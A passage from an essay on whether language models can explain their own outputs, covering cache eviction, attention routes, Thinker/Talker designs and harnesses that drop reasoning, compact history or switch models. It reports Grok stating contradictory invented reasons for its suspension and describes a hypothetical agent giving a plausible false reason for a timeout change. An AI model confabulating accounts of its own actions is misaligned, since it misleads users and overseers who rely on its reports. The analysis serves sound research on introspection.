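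DeLise and Cromelin tested whether models could still identify a secret code after its keys and values had left the cache. They gave five open models the code followed by filler text, keeping only the newest 512 positions in the cache. They then used each model to score four possible codes, so chance accuracy was 25 percent. Just after the code's own keys and values had left the cache, Muse Glimmer picked the right code in 100 percent of trials, Mistral 7B in 97 percent, Llama 3.1 8B in 82 percent, and two small Qwen models in 47 and 32 percent. The information had to come from later positions whose states were computed while the code was still in the cache. When the researchers instead recomputed the states from the last 512 tokens alone, accuracy fell to chance once the code was no longer among them.

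In this set-up, deleting the cache does lose information that cannot be recovered from the remaining text. The information also fades. In the hardest version, the instruction identifying the code left the window before the code appeared, and then the code left too. Muse Glimmer was right 62.9 percent of the time and Mistral 39.9 percent. The test was artificial and multiple-choice, and the researchers did not trace which states held the code. A model that picks the right code may have kept only a small part of what it computed earlier.

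Other methods delete, or evict, selected positions. DeLise and Cromelin describe two. StreamingLLM keeps the first few positions and the most recent ones, and it drops the same positions at every layer. H2O keeps the positions that have received the most attention so far. It adds up attention separately for each layer and head, so a position that it drops at one layer may survive at another. The question mark at position 11 might receive little attention until someone asks "Why Austin?", and by then H2O may have deleted its keys and values at some or all layers. If the program still has the text, it can restore the position by running the model over the text again.

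With compression, a later token can still read every earlier position, but in less detail. DeepSeek V3, released in late 2024, has a residual stream of 7,168 numbers, but each of its 61 layers stores only 576 numbers per position, according to the settings LIMINAL lists. That makes 35,136 numbers per position across all layers, about a fifth of what Llama 3.1 70B stores. Training determines which details are kept, and it presumably favours those that help predict later text. Users seldom ask how the model arrived at an answer, so details useful only for explaining that may be among the first lost.

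Some newer designs restrict access to earlier states further. Nvidia's Nemotron-H replaces most of its attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size running summary, so a later token can read individual earlier positions only at the few remaining attention layers. Those layers may still carry a good deal of information, like the centimetre of corpus callosum that BT's surgeon left intact.

### A route and its use

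In 2025, the pseudonymous writer janus posted *How information flows through transformers*, which disputes the common claim that language models cannot introspect on their earlier computation. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument. Information can travel up through the layers and across positions in any order, so between two points *n* layers and *m* positions apart there are C(*m* + *n*, *n*) routes, the number of ways to arrange *n* steps up among *m* steps across. For ten layers and ten positions, that is 184,756 routes. Because the cache makes earlier activations available to later computation, janus concludes that the architecture does not rule out introspection.

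The attention formula confirms this for everything up to the vector that enters the last layer. However many routes there are, none contains more attention steps than the model has layers, and none starts from the last layer's output. Janus also wrote that values pass on the stream without losing many dimensions. That is true of Llama 2 7B, in which every head has its own keys and values, but in Llama 3.1 70B the values have an eighth of the stream's width.

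In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) comes to the opposite conclusion. Sarkar argues that a real explanation of an output would refer to the training data, parameters or activations that produced it. But when a model writes an explanation, the process is "simply another execution of the language model", which predicts one token after another. If the model has no access to information about how the answer was produced, its explanation cannot reflect how the answer was produced. Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

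Sarkar's premise is sound for the model's parameters, its training data and the final probabilities. The model computes with its parameters, but attention cannot read them or the training data at any position. For activations, the premise is mostly false, because attention at position 15 receives keys and values computed from the states behind "Austin". Calling the explanation another execution does not change this. Even if the program starts again from the text alone, the model recomputes those states before producing the explanation.

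*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) still uses this argument. It cites Sarkar for the claim that language models lack access to the processes behind their outputs, but omits the condition, and concludes that explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. That may be right, but the claimed lack of access is a poor reason for thinking so. Another of the paper's reasons, that models tend to tell users what they want to hear, does not depend on access.

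Sarkar also cites studies in which models explained their outputs wrongly. Either a missing route to the earlier states or an unused one would explain these errors. The existence of a route, which Janus argues for, shows only that an explanation could draw on those states. Janus acknowledged that how models use these routes in practice is a separate question.

The way models are trained gives some reason to expect that they use the earlier states a later token can read. During training, errors in predicting later tokens produce corrections that pass back through attention and change how the model computes its states at earlier positions. Rofin and colleagues blocked these corrections in small transformers. The blocked models could not learn a task that required finding which tokens had most often followed "A" in the first half of a sequence and producing them in the second, because they never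 learned to prepare information at one position for use at another.

The researchers then trained one set of weights for the first part of the text and another for the second, with no training signal passing between them. They compare this double model to a split-brain patient. But the second set of weights still reads the keys and values that the first computes, so later states can still draw on earlier ones. A closer parallel would be a person with an intact corpus callosum who had never learned to use it.

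Ordinary training mainly rewards a model for predicting or producing suitable text. It can encourage the model to read the cached "Texas" if that helps with the next word of an explanation, but it doesn't favor the cached state if working out a plausible reason from "Dallas" and "Austin" does just as well. To find out which a model does, researchers have to change the cached states while keeping the text the same and see whether the model's reports change, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did.

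## Candidates for a cut-off module inside the network

Attention links an explanation to nearly everything the model computed earlier, but some part of the network might still hold information that doesn't reach the explanation. To match the silent hemisphere, that part would have to meet the conditions drawn from the patients: its information has no internal route to the explanation, it can act on that information, and the process writing the explanation doesn't detect that anything is missing. Several parts of a model look like candidates, mainly because engineers draw them as separate boxes.

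### Heads, feed-forward networks and experts

Attention heads and feed-forward networks are poor candidates because they add their results to the residual stream, where later components can read them. A head's intermediate calculations stay inside it, but all their inputs come from the stream, where other components can also read them. The patient's left hemisphere, by contrast, had access to neither the snow scene nor the right hemisphere's processing of it.

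Training could in principle produce a cut. Each component reads the stream through learned matrices, which pick up only some of the directions in it. Suppose a feed-forward network wrote information in a direction that affected the next word but that no later layer passed on to other positions. That information could determine the answer without ever reaching the explanation. This already happens to whatever the last layer adds, but for it to happen to an earlier layer's output, dozens of later layers would all have to fail to pass the information on.

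Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from Alibaba's Qwen team whose main part has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token. An expert that the router doesn't pick computes nothing for that token, so it holds no information about the token and can't influence the answer. The experts that do run add their results to the stream like any other feed-forward network. The expert that supplied "Texas" may be idle by the time the model explains "Austin", but its result is still in the cache.

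### Image and audio encoders

Models that take pictures or sound usually process them first in separate networks called encoders. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes the newest Qwen model of this kind, which has one encoder for images, one for general audio and one for the direction and distance of sounds. The general audio encoder starts from 128 numbers for every 10 milliseconds of sound and condenses 16 of these steps into one token. A further stage converts the encoders' outputs into vectors the language model can process.

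If an encoder drops a detail, the language model has no other way to get it, and the encoder can't act on it independently. The lost detail is therefore more like something too small for the eye to resolve than like the snow scene, which the patient's right hemisphere could still act on by pointing with the left hand.

A detail can also shape what the encoder passes on without being passed on itself. For example, a faint texture in a photograph of a husky might lead the encoder to produce vectors that suggest a wolf. The language model would then answer "wolf" and, if asked why, might mention the ears. The texture would have caused the answer, but the vectors might carry no trace of it except the mistaken suggestion of a wolf. This case meets the first condition and, in a limited way, the second. But people with intact brains are in much the same position when they recognise a face and can't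 say which features they relied on, so the case supports the comparison with the interpreter more than the one with the surgery.

### A separate module for speech

The Qwen models that generate speech use two transformers, the Thinker and the Talker. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which introduced the design, compares the Thinker to a brain and the Talker to a mouth. *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which the Thinker generates the reply as text tokens and the Talker converts each one into audio tokens.

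The Talker seems a natural match for the patient's left hemisphere, since it speaks and may lack the information behind the words. How much it lacks depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it received the Thinker's internal representations as well as the text. Qwen3-Omni stopped passing on the representations of text, on the grounds that the tokens carry effectively the same information. Its Talker receives the text, features from the audio and images, and the conversation so far. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a Talker that also works from the text and the multimodal inputs. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes a small open model whose Talker does receive internal states.

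None of this affects the reasons the system gives, because the Thinker generates the text of an explanation and the Talker only converts it to speech. If the explanation of "Austin" is false, a gap between the two modules is not the cause.

The analogy fits better if the roles are reversed and the question is about the voice. The Talker controls tone, loudness and emotion, and in Qwen3-Omni it can have its own system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model). Suppose the developer instructs only the Talker to sound mournful, and the user asks, "Why do you sound so sad?" The Thinker has to write the answer. The technical report describes information passing from the Thinker to the Talker but no route back, so the Thinker would have neither the instruction nor an internal record of the tone. Its information about the tone would come from the user's question, much as the left hemisphere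 learned about the shovel by seeing the hand.

In this arrangement, the speech module corresponds to the silent hemisphere. The Talker can act on the instruction, but the instruction has no internal route to the process that writes the explanation. If the Thinker replied that the user's story about a sick dog had moved it, the third condition would hold too, but that reply is hypothetical. Even then, the cut would affect only explanations of how the system sounded. It would also depend on the developer giving the two modules different instructions, so it resembles a system built from several models more than a division within one.

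### Two mechanisms and a banana

A cut might also run between mechanisms that an ordinary language model formed during training, rather than between modules that engineers designed. An experiment at Anthropic is sometimes taken as evidence of this. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a yes-or-no question: whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", and when they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered "No".

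The model compared the colour in the question with the banana using two kinds of attention heads. The attention of what the researchers call concordance heads rose when the two matched and fell when they didn't, while discordance heads showed the opposite pattern. The researchers had expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare that with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

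To check this, they changed the input to these heads on the question about yellow, weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one. The answer flipped to "No". Amplifying a single head's output could also flip it. The same heads seemed to check sums. When asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the model apparently used a feature for numbers that are five apart instead of adding the numbers first.

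Josh Batson, one of the researchers, discussed the experiment with Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review (2026). In Heaven's summary, one part of the model supplies the fact that bananas are yellow and another supplies the judgement that "Bananas are yellow" is true. Batson compared a model that contradicts itself to a book that praises pizza on page 5 and pasta on page 17, and said it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks.

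The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reported this and added that the two mechanisms "aren't connected to each other", which the experiment does not show. The two sets of heads read the same features and write to the same stream, and their results feed into the same choice between "Yes" and "No". Kamath and colleagues found that the model could check statements about a banana's colour without first recalling the colour, but they did not test whether information from the recall mechanism could reach the checking mechanism.

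The finding still matters for explanations, because if Claude said that it had remembered the colour of bananas and compared it with the question, it would be describing a sensible method that it probably hadn't used. But such a false account doesn't require a cut between parts of the network, since later layers could read the results of the method it did use from the residual stream.

### Zhang's "computational split-brain syndrome"

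Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, makes the most direct claim that language models have split brains. Zhang asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. The model said that 9.11 was larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. GPT-4o also said that 9.11 was larger. Yet both models could explain correctly how to compare decimals, and Claude correctly compared these two numbers as a worked example. Zhang calls this a "computational split-brain syndrome", in which the pathways for explaining a procedure and for carrying it out are separate.

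The syndrome is closer to D.R.'s case than to the chicken-claw case, where the action was sensible and the explanation was wrong. D.R.'s left hand could not make signs unaided because the hemisphere controlling it could not get what it needed from the other hemisphere. For Zhang's comparison to hold, something similar would have to keep the rule for comparing decimals from reaching the process that compares them.

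The wrong answer suggests that Claude had the information it needed but failed to use it. Claude justified the answer by writing that "90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place", which is the right comparison and shows that 9.9 is larger than 9.11, but it drew the opposite conclusion in the same sentence. The comparison was already in the text and available to every layer.

Zhang also looked inside a model, LLaMA2-7B-chat. The test used 250 arithmetic problems, each written as an instruction ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts…"), as an equation (56 × 76 = 4256) and as a short story ending in the result. Zhang turned each text into a vector and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The instructions formed a separate group, and on average the equations and stories were closer to each other than either was to the instructions.

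The difference between the vectors is weak evidence of separate pathways. The sums and the stories both contained the answer and the instructions did not, so one would expect the vectors to differ even in a model with a single pathway. One can also infer little from the distance between two vectors about whether information can pass from one to the other. In Zhang's own equations, every attention and feed-forward step adds its result to the same stream. The reported experiments only compare vectors. To show a severed route, Zhang would have had to change the model's representation of the rule and find that its calculations stayed the same when they should have changed.

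Zhang attributes the syndrome to the models' architecture and training, and predicts that it will persist at any scale. Zhang argues partly that one pass through a transformer can't multiply exactly, because multiplication lies outside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. But multiplying whole numbers is a standard example of a problem inside that class, so this limit does not rule out exact multiplication. Zhang tested models from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones are much better at mathematics. The tested models' errors with decimals are evidence that a model can state a rule and fail to apply it, but people with intact brains do that too.

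### What it would take to divide a model

If no existing part of a language model is cut off in the right way, researchers could try to build one that is. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) raise this possibility in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They were responding to Anthropic's discovery of a set of internal representations that Claude is ready to put into words, which Anthropic calls the J-space. They write that Claude "has no hemispheres", but would like to know whether a "suitably partitioned model" could host two J-spaces that sometimes disagree.

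They leave the partition itself undefined, but the structure of a transformer determines much of what it would involve. Suppose that engineers divide the residual stream into two halves, *a* and *b*. A matrix that reads the whole stream and writes back to it normally mixes them:

new *a* = *W*₁ *a* + *W*₂ *b*

new *b* = *W*₃ *a* + *W*₄ *b*

Cutting the connection means setting *W*₂ and *W*₃ to zero in every layer. Each attention head and each feed-forward unit would then have to read from and write to one half only. In Llama 3.1 70B, that would give each half 4,096 numbers and 32 heads per layer.

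Smaller leaks would remain. Transformers rescale the stream according to its overall size, so a large *b* would shrink *a* and send it a faint signal unless each half had its own rescaling. The engineers would also have to give some words to only one half, as Gazzaniga did with pictures, and keep the silent half from contributing to the scores for the next word. Any text that both halves could read would allow cross-cueing.

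The silent half would still need some way to act, or it would fail the second condition. To have its own J-space by Anthropic's method, it would also have to influence the words the model goes on to produce, because the method finds the J-space by measuring how internal states influence those words. Each half would therefore need its own written output, and the silent half's output would have to be hidden from the other half.

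Cutting a finished model would probably do too much damage. Surgeons can cut the corpus callosum because it is a distinct bundle of fibres. Dehaene and Naccache point out that the J-space has no units of its own and consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. Splitting the stream down the middle would cut through most of the model's concepts and remove half the entries in the matrices that mix the stream. If the model then explained itself badly, the damage alone could be the reason.

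A safer method would be to train the two halves together from the start, joined by a small set of connections, and remove those connections afterwards. The researchers would then have to show that the halves met the standard for disconnection that Bekir and colleagues applied to their patients. If they did, the researchers could have the silent half choose a picture and ask the other half to explain the choice. An answer of "I don't know" would mean that the model lacked an interpreter even though its halves were disconnected.

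## Deployments that withhold the causes of a model's earlier actions

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", and a conversation seems continuous only because a program resends the earlier text each time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the code around a model its harness. The harness builds the prompt, keeps track of the conversation and runs tools such as web search. If the harness leaves out the text that led to an action, the model cannot read that text when someone asks why it acted, even though nothing inside the model is cut.

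### Reasoning that disappears between turns

Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers call it reasoning or thinking, and they often hide it from users. Models differ in whether they can still read it after the user's next message. The table gives the rules from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, Anthropic's *Context editing*, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* and the documentation of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. A turn means everything the model writes, and every tool it uses, between one user message and the next.

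| Model | Earlier reasoning that the model can read |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and earlier OpenAI reasoning models | The current turn only, by default |
| GPT-5.6 | All turns, by default |
| Claude Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku from 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | All turns, by default |
| Earlier Claude models | The last turn only, by default |
| DeepSeek V4 | Turns in which the model used a tool |
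| Kimi K3 | Whatever the developer sends back, which should be all of it |

A harness can lose reasoning that the model would otherwise have kept. If a developer turns on Anthropic's feature for clearing old thinking without specifying how much to keep, only the latest turn's thinking survives, even on models that normally keep everything. Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, warns that a developer who rebuilds the model's message by hand and forgets the reasoning field leaves the model without its reasoning.

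Developers can check the API response to see whether a model's earlier reasoning was withheld. OpenAI's responses include a field, `reasoning.context`, that gives the rule in force, and Anthropic's responses show under `applied_edits` how many turns of thinking the clearing feature removed. The transcript on the screen doesn't reliably show what reasoning the model has. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the reasoning that people see from Claude is a summary by a different model, and Claude never receives that summary. On many recent Claude models, the developer by default gets no readable reasoning, only an encrypted copy that Anthropic's servers decode when the harness sends it back. So a person may be reading reasons that the model no longer has, or seeing none while the model has them all. Asking the model for its reasoning is also unreliable, because several Claude models may refuse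 such requests even when the reasoning is there.

Removing the reasoning also removes its trace from the model's internal states. A model that receives the same text twice recomputes the same states, but here the text has changed. Suppose a model writes 300 tokens of reasoning about the Dallas question before it answers "Austin". The answer is then at position 312, and its state depends on all 311 tokens before it. Once the harness drops the reasoning, "Austin" moves to position 12:

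original state at "Austin" = *f*(question, reasoning, "Austin")

recomputed state at "Austin" = *f*(question, "Austin")

where *f* is the same computation with the same weights. Any other reasoning that ended in "Austin" would leave an identical recomputed state, so that state cannot show which reasoning the model wrote. A longer answer might preserve some clues in its wording. The position that produced "Austin", at the end of the reasoning, no longer exists. The question mark now comes directly before the answer, and its state reflects what the model would have answered without thinking, which on a hard problem may be something else.

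Anthropic confirms that clearing thinking invalidates the cache from that point on, so the model must reprocess the later text. If the model kept using the answer's old keys and values, some of the reasoning might survive in them, as the secret code did in DeLise and Cromelin's tests.

Losing its earlier reasoning can make a model perform much worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model could read its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model scored 13.3 percent on the public games under these conditions, and 38.3 percent when OpenAI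 kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI gives no score for either change alone, and the model was tested on playing the games, not on explaining its moves. But if it had been asked to explain a move in the official harness, it would have been in much the same position as the patient explaining the shovel.

### Truncated, cleared and summarised history

Models can only process a limited amount of text at once, so a harness has to shorten long conversations. The crudest method is truncation, which drops the oldest messages, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did. The remaining messages may contain no sign that earlier ones existed. Anthropic's *Context windows* notes that chat interfaces can work this way too. Since Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's API has returned an error instead of silently cutting text that is too long. A developer can detect truncation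 by comparing the latest request with the full log.

Anthropic also offers a more selective method, which clears old tool results such as file contents. By default, it starts when the conversation passes 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. The model can still see that it opened a certain file, but the contents are replaced by a placeholder saying they were removed. The patient had no such notice about the snow scene. A model that reads the placeholder has good grounds for answering that it no longer has the file.

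Compaction replaces a conversation's history with a summary. In Anthropic's example, nearly 100,000 tokens shrink to two or three thousand. On later requests, the system drops every message before the summary (Anthropic, *Compaction*), although one option keeps the most recent turns word for word (Anthropic, *Compaction overview*). OpenAI also has a compaction feature, which carries the context forward so that developers can drop earlier items.

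Whether the reason for an action survives compaction depends on what the summary includes. One of Anthropic's default prompts calls for "decisions made and their rationale", which should help. But that rationale is written after the fact. If the model has already lost its original reasoning, it may write down a merely plausible reason and later treat it as a record of what happened. A later explanation could then match the summary and still be false. Developers can also assign the summary to a cheaper model, which must then explain decisions it did not make.

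The only sure way to check a summary is to compare it with the original. When Anthropic clears old results on its servers, the developer's program still has the full history. Compaction that runs in the developer's program overwrites that history, so the developer has to save a copy first.

### Changed instructions, edited turns and substitute models

The harness sends the system prompt with every request, so the developer can replace it partway through a conversation. Suppose a shop instructs its assistant to favour one brand of kettle, the assistant recommends that brand, and the shop then deletes the instruction. If the customer asks why it recommended that brand, the model can read its recommendation but not the instruction behind it. The model's states at the recommendation also change, because they depend on the preceding text.

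A harness can also rewrite the model's earlier messages or insert a prefill, which is text that someone else wrote in the model's turn. If the shop changes the recommendation to a different brand, the customer's question is about words that no computation in the model produced, so there is no hidden reason to recover. People in the swapped-photograph experiment were in a similar position when they defended a choice they had not made. Researchers have tested in the laboratory whether models can tell a prefill from their own words.

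Some of Anthropic's newest models come with a check that catches certain edits to a conversation. A block of thinking is valid only if the system prompt, tools and messages before it are unchanged. If a developer changes any of these, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the thinking dropped, in which case the model answers without it. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* says people had been editing conversations to make Claude print its hidden reasoning, which they could use to train other models. The check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since August 31, 2026 on four other models. It protects the reasoning and reveals edits only incidentally, so it doesn't protect conversations that contain no thinking.

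Sometimes a different model takes over partway through a conversation. A router may send each message to whichever model seems suitable, or a fallback model may step in when the first one refuses a request. The substitute receives the visible conversation but often not the earlier model's reasoning. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* gives the example of a conversation that moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 cannot read Fable 5.1's reasoning, so the system leaves it out of the request to Opus 5.5 without raising an error. Similarly, no permitted fallback model can read the reasoning of the model that refused.

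The response lists the missing blocks under `input_transformations`, where a developer can find them but a user probably never will. If the user asks "Why did you do that?", the question now goes to a different model from the one that acted.

### Sub-agents and old logs

In some systems a main model delegates parts of a task to sub-agents, which work in separate conversations, and then combines their results. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 can work this way, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. If a sub-agent reports only that the cheapest reliable supplier is Hansen, the main model has that sentence and the task it assigned, but not the other suppliers' prices or the bad review that ruled one of them out. A developer can find these in the sub-agent's transcript, if the system kept one. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default.

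A similar gap occurs when a model uses an ordinary program to do the work. GPT-5.6 can write a short program that runs several searches, filters the results and returns only a few lines to the model. If the harness keeps the program in the history, the model can state the filtering rule but cannot describe the rejected items. OpenAI advises against this method when the final answer must preserve citations.

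When a user opens a new session to ask about last week's work, the model has only the information the user provides. If the user asks "Why did you delete the backup?" and provides nothing else, the question is the model's only information about the deletion. If the user adds a log, the model can process the messages and tool calls, but the log may contain the reasoning only in encrypted form, which remains unreadable when pasted into a message. The model also processes the log as a user-supplied document surrounded by different text, so the states it computes differ from those behind the original actions.

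### An agent that changed a timeout

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a web shop's settings. The agent reads in a notes file that the payment company cuts off any request after 30 seconds. It decides in its reasoning to stay below that limit, changes the shop's timeout from 60 seconds to 25, and tells the user, "I've updated the timeout." Many messages later, the user asks why. The agent might answer that a shorter timeout makes the shop feel faster, which is plausible but isn't the reason it made the change.

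| What the harness has done | What the model can read | What has become of the real reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | The note, the decision, the edit and the message | The model can read it |
| Dropped the reasoning | The note, the edit and the message | The model can infer it from the note |
| Cleared the old tool results | The request to open the notes, a placeholder, the decision and the edit | It survives if the reasoning mentioned the limit |
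| Cleared the tool results and the reasoning | The request to open the notes, a placeholder and the edit | The model can tell only that it opened some notes first |
| Truncated the oldest messages, including the note and the decision | The edit and the message, if they are recent enough | It is gone |
| Summarised the history without the note | "Changed the timeout from 60 to 25" | It is gone |
| Summarised the history with the reason | "Changed the timeout to stay under the payment company's limit" | The model can repeat it |
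| Replaced the system prompt, if the warning was there and not in a file | The edit, the message and the new system prompt | It is gone, unless the reasoning survives and mentioned it |
| Rewritten the message and removed the note and the reasoning | "I've lowered the timeout to speed up the shop" | A false reason has taken its place |
| Switched to a model that cannot read the reasoning | The note, the edit and the message | The new model can infer why another model acted |
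| Given the job to a sub-agent | The assignment and "Settings tidied" | It is in the sub-agent's transcript |
| Started a fresh session with the old log | Whatever the log contains | The model can infer it if the log includes the note |

The case where the summary omits the note is the most similar to the split-brain patient's choice of the shovel. In both, the action is visible, its cause is missing, and a plausible reason is easy to think of.

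In most of these cases, the agent has another way to find out why it acted. If the notes file still exists and the agent can open it, it can read the warning again. It could then honestly say that it probably made the change because of the note. Finding the note doesn't prove that the agent read it before making the change. A researcher who wanted to know what the model had retained would first have to block access to the file.

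### Causes that were never in the text

Restoring the missing text helps only if it contained the cause. If a company retrains a model and its answers become blunter, the cause is a change in its weights, which no earlier message records. The model cannot inspect its weights, so it can report the retraining only if someone tells it or its training data described it. People's decisions about a model, such as taking it offline, may not affect its weights or the text in its context.

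The best-known example of a chatbot explaining such a decision involves Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops and runs on the social network X. X briefly suspended Grok's account on August 11, 2025. *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*, a report by the news agency AFP, describes several different explanations Grok gave when users asked why. One was that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Others blamed technical bugs, X's rules on hateful conduct, or users who had flagged incorrect answers. Grok told an AFP reporter that a July update had loosened its filters, and it accused Musk and xAI of "censoring me".

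Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory answers, and NDTV (2025) reports that Grok also denied the suspension, dismissing a screenshot of it as old. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He had an interest in playing the matter down, but he was very probably right that Grok didn't know, since the decision was made outside the model. AFP found no official explanation, although Gizmodo reports that X referred vaguely to "inappropriate posts", so one of Grok's answers may have been correct. Grok may also have picked up some of its answers from what users were writing. But it stated incompatible accounts as fact, when its evidence only supported saying that it didn't know.

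AFP also recalls an incident from May 2025, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". David Caswell, an AI expert, asked Grok who might have modified its system prompt, and it offered a guess, naming Musk as the "most likely" culprit. If the modification was to the system prompt, Grok could have read the new instruction while it was there, but the text probably never included the name of the person who added it.

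These cases support the comparison with the interpreter, because Grok produced reasons without having the real ones. But no part of Grok had the reason for the suspension, so the cases give little support to the comparison with a divided brain.

### How close this comes to a callosotomy

Most of these arrangements meet the first condition for a counterpart to the split brain, provided one specifies exactly which information is withheld. When the harness drops the reasoning but keeps the notes file, the model's explanation can still draw on the warning but not on the decision based on it. When a summary omits both the warning and the decision, the explanation can draw on neither.

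The second condition, that some part of the system holds the information and can act on it, rules out many of these deployments. While the patient was talking about the chicken shed, his right hemisphere still held the snow scene and could have pointed at the shovel again. A model whose reasoning has been deleted is more like someone who has walked into the kitchen and forgotten why, because the reasoning can't affect anything after the one action it influenced.

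Sub-agents meet the second condition, because one that is still running can change files for reasons the main model cannot read while the main model answers the user. Switching between models comes fairly close to meeting it. Opus 5.5 cannot read Fable 5.1's earlier reasoning while Opus 5.5 is answering, but Fable 5.1 can act on that reasoning as soon as it returns.

Whether a model can detect the gap depends partly on what the harness leaves in its context. A placeholder, a summary or a record of delegation shows that something is missing, but dropped reasoning, edited messages or a change of model may leave no sign. A model could still answer "I don't know" in those cases. Developer guides describe only what a model receives, so they can't be used to predict how often it will answer that way. Grok's answers are evidence that a commercial chatbot has invented an answer to fill such a gap,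 but they come from one system in 2025.

The fourth condition allows information to pass through outward behaviour, and the main model can read the files its sub-agents change. The closest match to a split-brain patient would therefore be a system that recorded a sub-agent's actions in the main model's history as the main model's own. The main model would see a record of itself changing the timeout, the sub-agent would still have the reason, and nothing would show that two agents were involved. If the main model then confidently gave a reason of its own, all four conditions would hold.

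Nearly all of these losses can be reversed, unlike a surgeon's cut. If the harness sends the missing text to the same model again, the model can read it and also recomputes the states that went with it. Developers can therefore ask the same question with and without the missing text and see whether the explanation changes, an experiment that nobody could run on a split-brain patient. To do this, they need to have kept the text, and the model must still be available. If the cause was a change to the weights, resending the conversation will not restore it, even if the log is complete.

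## Random sampling as a cause that no internal state records

A random draw, made outside the network, picks each token of a model's answer. When two tokens are both likely, the draw determines which one appears. The draw is therefore one cause of the answer that the text doesn't record, even if a harness keeps every word of the conversation.

### From scores to a token

The softmax function turns the network's score *z* for each token into a probability:

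*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*) over all tokens *j*

*T* is the temperature, a setting sent to the program with the request. A low temperature favours tokens with high scores, and a high one spreads the probability more evenly. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next steps, each treated as a single token, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

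| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

To sample a token, the program can lay these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generate a random number between 0 and 1, and pick the token whose stretch contains it. At temperature 1, looking up the order covers 0 to 0.637 and escalating the case covers 0.637 to 0.839. If the number is 0.70, the agent escalates the case. With the same scores and the same number at temperature 0.5, it would look up the order instead.

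The number comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who saves the seed can repeat the draw if everything else stays the same. Hydari and Iqbal warn against imagining that the network itself tries out lines of reasoning at random.

### Lisbon at 0.55 and Porto at 0.45

A second way of sampling, the Gumbel-max trick, separates the network's contribution from that of chance. The program adds a random number *g* to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the largest total:

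chosen token = the *i* with the largest ln *p*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ, where *g*ᵢ = −ln(−ln *u*ᵢ)

Each *u*ᵢ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. Noise made this way follows a Gumbel distribution, and with it each token has exactly its softmax probability of being chosen. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) points out that fixing the noise fixes the whole text.

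Suppose a user asks a model which city to visit, and the model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.55 and "Porto" 0.45.

| | Lisbon | Porto |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Log-probability | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Noise | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Total | −0.40 | 0.10 |

Porto wins. Its surprise, the negative of its log-probability, is 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and Lisbon's would have been 0.60. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is the distribution's entropy:

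0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.69 nats

A fair coin has almost the same entropy.

The model's internal states can explain why both cities were likely. Perhaps the user mentioned port wine, which raised Porto's probability from 0.30 to 0.45. If the model then cites the port wine, it is citing something that did make Porto more likely. But Lisbon was still more likely than Porto, so the port wine alone can't explain why Porto was sampled. Porto was sampled because its noise exceeded Lisbon's by more than 0.20, the difference between their log-probabilities.

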